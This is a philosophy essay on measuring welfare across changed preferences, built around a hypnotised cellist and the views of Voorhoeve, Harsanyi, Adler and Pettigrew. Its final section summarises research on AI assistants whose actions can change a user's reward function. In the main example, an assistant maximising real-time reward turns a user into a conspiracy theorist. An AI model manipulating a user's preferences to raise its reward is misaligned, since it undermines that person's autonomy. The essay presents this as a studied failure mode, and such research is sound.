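| 1 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1.9 | −6.1 |

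The hypnosis comes out ahead if the multiplier is more than 8/19, or about 0.42, and behind if it is less. We can't determine the multiplier from Nora's rankings on either day, including her rankings of lotteries.

People usually make a simpler claim, that Nora the reader is better off than Nora the cellist would have been. This claim compares the reader's 20 with the cellist's 10, so it depends on the zero as well as the unit. If we subtract 15 from both numbers in the Tuesday function, it still represents the same preferences, but the reader's 20 becomes 5, which is less than the cellist's 10.

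Such comparisons may still be meaningful. Parents often judge that one child wants a turn on the swing much more than the other does, but they use evidence beyond the two children's preference rankings. Anyone who claims that a person is better off after her preferences are altered has to explain what similar evidence supports the claim.

### When people change their minds about what to want

Voorhoeve wants a measure of welfare that a society could use to decide questions of justice. It should respect each person's view of her own good and not take sides between reasonable views of what makes a life go well. Arneson had argued that the satisfaction of a person's ideally informed, self-regarding preferences meets both requirements. Voorhoeve replies that people care which preferences they have and can change their minds about which are good to have.

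A person's *preference type* is everything that determines how she would evaluate her situation, tastes and values. Her limited preferences, such as one between art school and business school, hold this type fixed, while her extended preferences let it vary.

A change in limited preferences alone causes no difficulty. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who wants to have her birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but prefers steak when the day comes. Throughout, she ranks combinations of a meal and a taste by how much pleasure they give her. We can therefore use this ranking to compare fish with a taste for fish, steak with a taste for steak, and the two mismatched dinners. If Nora cared only about pleasure on both days, we could compare her two lives in the same way.

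Paul, the artist who could become a banker, is a harder case. Voorhoeve gives a score of 1 to the combination of life and tastes that a person ranks highest and 0 to the one she ranks lowest, and uses lotteries to place the others. As an artist, Paul gives 0.8 to being a struggling artist with an artist's tastes and 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's tastes. If he became that banker, he would give the banker's life a 1.

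One way to measure Paul's welfare is to judge each life by the extended preferences he would have in it. By this measure, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. While he is an artist, Paul disagrees that this would be an improvement, but his disagreement doesn't affect the measure. Turning him into a banker therefore counts as better than helping him remain an artist, even though he wants to remain one.

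We could instead judge both lives by the preferences Paul has now, as an artist. The banker's life then gets 0.3, which respects the artist's preferences. But suppose Paul becomes a banker anyway, and someone then offers to restore his old tastes. By this measure, restoring them would be an improvement, although Paul the banker would think it made him worse off.

A compromise might weight each set of preferences by how long the person has it. Voorhoeve supposes that Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. The weighted average would imply that evening classes to revive his taste for art would be good for him, even though he now sees no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that every measure of this kind either neglects a person's interest in shaping their future preferences or judges their later life by values they no longer hold.

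He assumes throughout that nobody has coerced Paul or subverted his ability to think, because either might discredit what Paul says afterwards. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still judge Nora by her Monday preferences, but their reason would be how the hypnotist changed her, not the amount of satisfaction in each life.

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values all recognise, such as health, leisure, family, friends and success in one's main projects. The list should also include conditions that enable people to keep or develop the tastes they want. By this measure, the hypnotist deprived Nora of something even if she is now delighted with the book. Critics usually object that a single list with fixed weights can't fully respect each person's view of her own good. Voorhoeve answers that preference satisfaction can't do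 so either once extended preferences change. This is a fair answer to Arneson, though it won't satisfy people who adopted a desire theory because they thought nothing could be good for someone who didn't want it.

### Putting oneself in another person's place

Harsanyi had earlier used the idea of extended preferences to compare the welfare of different people. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, explains this idea using *histories*, each of which pairs a person with an outcome. A spectator ranks histories by imagining that she has everything the person has in that outcome, including the person's tastes, and asking which position she would prefer.

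A spectator could do this for Nora. He would imagine playing the cello with a cellist's tastes, and reading *The Song of Roland* with a reader's tastes. If he also ranked lotteries between such positions, his ranking would put both lives on one scale. Harsanyi thought all spectators would have the same extended preferences, so it wouldn't matter whom we asked.

Adler raises two objections to basing the comparison on empathy. First, the spectator may be unable to have some of a person's features without becoming someone else, in which case he can't imagine *himself* in her position. Second, he may prefer one position to another for reasons unrelated to welfare. For example, he might prefer being a poor nurse to being a rich arms dealer because he thinks selling arms is wrong, even if he believes the dealer is better off.

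The first objection can still apply when Nora compares her own two lives. Although she would be the same person in both, a change in her tastes could be hard to imagine from the inside, as it is for someone trying to picture life as a parent. The second objection applies fully. On Monday, Nora might hate the thought of becoming a reader because it would mean letting down her quartet, but that reaction would be little evidence of how good the reader's life would be for her.

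Adler would replace empathy with sympathy, meaning concern for the person living the life. A sympathetic spectator asks which outcome he would prefer if he cared about Nora, and also draws on his judgements about well-being. He doesn't have to imagine being her. Adler allows such spectators to disagree, and his approach can leave some pairs of lives unranked.

Sympathy is a better guide than a wish to be in someone's place, but a friend who cares about Nora still has to decide whether to want what she wanted on Monday or what she wants on Tuesday. Two equally caring friends could decide differently, one out of loyalty to Nora the cellist and the other because he sees how happy Nora the reader is. They would be disagreeing about what is good for someone whose preferences have changed, which is the question the scale was supposed to help us answer.

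### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how someone should decide when her values have changed or may change. He treats the person as a group. In a blog post about deciding whether to adopt a child, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. Each self has a utility function, and the person should choose using a weighted average of these functions.

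Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a group's view should be no further from its members' views than it has to be. If one self gives an outcome 3 and another gives it 10, a collective score of 12 is needlessly far from both, because 10 is closer to each. If the collective score is between 3 and 10, no alternative is closer to both. He extends this to selves that evaluate many outcomes at once, and shows that collective scores are a weighted average of the selves' scores exactly when no alternative is closer to every self's scores.

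In his main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now gives police work 3 and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α that of her future self, and ignore her past selves. The scores are:

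Police: 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α is less than 5/7. If her present self has more weight than that, she should choose conservation.

Aneri is choosing for herself, but we can apply the same calculation to Nora. If the hypnotist leaves her alone, her Monday and Tuesday selves are both cellists, and the average is 10. If he hypnotises her, her Monday self gives the outcome 2 and her Tuesday self gives it 20, or perhaps 50 if he makes the longing stronger. This assumes for now that all these numbers are on one scale.

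| Weight of her Monday self | No hypnosis | Hypnosis, reader gives 20 | Hypnosis, reader gives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 14.6 | 35.6 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 9.2 | 21.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.8 | 6.8 |

With a weight of 0.6, the cellist outvotes the ordinary reader but not the more passionate one. Even with a weight of 0.9, she would lose to a reader who scored the new life above 82. If a reader's score has no upper limit, the cellist is certain to win only with a weight of 1, which means ignoring the reader's wishes entirely. The vote is also unusual because the hypnotist creates one of the voters.

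A scale with a maximum would give the cellist more protection. On Voorhoeve's scale from 0 to 1, becoming a banker scores 0.3α + 1(1 − α), where α is the weight of Paul's present self, and remaining an artist scores 0.8. Becoming a banker scores higher only if α is below 2/7. Above that, making the banker more enthusiastic could not reverse the result, because he already gives his life the highest possible score.

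But Pettigrew argues against setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Suppose the worst outcome someone has considered is worth 0 and the best is worth 20, so a life worth 10 is halfway up the scale. If he then imagines a horror worth −20, the same life is three quarters of the way up. It would be strange if he could improve his life by imagining a worse outcome. Voorhoeve avoids this problem by using the best and worst of all *possible* combinations, but his scale still implies that the highest-ranked life is worth the same to a fanatic as to someone who doesn't care strongly about anything.

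Another approach is to look for something the person values equally before and after the change. Nora might like tea more than coffee by the same amount on both days. According to Pettigrew, such a judgement can fix the unit but not the zero, because the tea is only one part of an outcome whose other parts she now values differently. He needs the zero too, since Aneri's choice affects which future self she will have.

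His own solution is to compare a change in how much someone values an outcome with the gap in value between two outcomes. Nora used to prefer the cellist's life to the reader's by 10 − 2 = 8. Suppose she says on Tuesday that her opinion of the reader's life has risen by that amount. The Tuesday function should then give the reader's life 2 + 8 = 10. If she adds that her opinion of the cellist's life has fallen by the same amount, the function should give that life 10 − 8 = 2. These two judgements determine the whole Tuesday function, and her scores of 20 and 1 become 10 and 2.

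On this scale the hypnosis gets 2α + 10(1 − α), which is less than 10 whenever the Monday self has any weight. The hypnotist seemed to have an advantage because of the numbers we had assumed for Tuesday. If Nora had reported a larger rise in her opinion of the reader's life, the hypnotist might have won.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons about themselves. This may be true of Aneri, who can remember what she used to care about. The assumption is riskier for Nora, because a hypnotist who can give her a longing may also be able to change how strongly she remembers loving the cello. The scale would then depend on her report of a memory the hypnotist had altered.

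Nora's meta-preferences can't replace the weights, either. Pettigrew points out that meta-preferences can change along with the preferences they are about, so we would have to choose between Nora's wish on Monday to remain a cellist and her wish on Tuesday to remain a reader. Like Watson, he sees no general reason to give higher-order wishes priority.

The second half of the book is about how to set the weights. For someone like Aneri, it may be acceptable for the weights to partly reflect how much she identifies with the person she will become. The hypnotist can't rely on this, because he is deciding for someone else and has an interest in giving the reader a large share of the weight.

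Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers a closer parallel. A man is firmly against adopting a child. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into it, and he comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. Under a well-known test from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, an influence is compatible with someone's autonomy if they are happy with it once they know how it worked. The government's methods pass this test, yet they seem incompatible with the man's autonomy.

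In a separate paper on nudging, Pettigrew uses the weighted average to look for a better test. Averaging improves on asking the man afterwards because it still counts his original opposition when he no longer feels it. But a strong enough love for the child can outweigh that opposition. If the government's methods would be wrong even then, the objection to them must come from something other than the average.

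### An assistant that can change the person it serves

The government and the hypnotist both set out to change someone. An assistant that only tries to satisfy a person's preferences could also end up changing her, if that is an effective way to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for artificial assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

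At each step in their model, the person has a cognitive state, which includes her preferences and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has a *reward function*, which scores what happens at a step. The assistant's actions can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, so to say what the assistant should aim at, we have to choose which of her reward functions scores each step.

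Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain material. Bob gives the first showing a score of −100, but once it has changed him, he gives each later showing 100. If the assistant aims to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it has reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have a similar aim.

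They compare eight possible aims and find a fault in each:

| Aim | Preferences that score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Encourages changes that make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock them in, or leave her later self miserable |
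| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Can't help her improve on that course, and can still change her in unwanted ways |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, if they develop as they would have without the assistant | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait, and prevents planning |
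| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still turn her against it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

Judging by the initial preferences does not protect Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants. The assistant will then try to keep him one, and will change him back if he later loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, even though he would rate every further step −10.

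ParetoUD, the authors' own proposal, permits a course of action only if every reward function the person could come to have ranks it at least as high as having the assistant do nothing. It then rules out any permitted course if another permitted course scores higher on at least one function and no lower on the others. The rule only compares scores from the same function, so it needs no common scale. It would forbid Nora's hypnosis, however strong the longing, because the Monday function gives 2 to the hypnosis and 10 to leaving her alone.

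However, the rule also lets preferences block an action even if nobody has imposed them yet. Suppose an assistant could hypnotise Nora but wants only to help her book a rehearsal room. The reader she could become would rather she played less, so the rule may forbid the booking, even if the assistant never hypnotises her and that reader never exists. A necessitarian view, which counts only preferences that will exist whatever we choose, would ignore the reader's preferences.

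Carroll and colleagues doubt that the formal structure of a case can always show which aim is right. We could keep Bob's numbers but suppose he is a frightened child whom the assistant is teaching to swim. He hates the first lesson and loves the rest, and most of us would now want the assistant to go ahead.

Their model also can't directly express meta-preferences. A reward function can give a low score to an action such as hypnosis, but it can't score the replacement of one reward function by another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting reward functions do this might better capture personal autonomy and which kinds of influence are legitimate. ParetoUD could then protect someone who minds only the change in her tastes, as Nora might with the old maps. But her possible selves would also have more to disagree about, since each could want to keep its own tastes, and ParetoUD might then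 allow the assistant to do even less.
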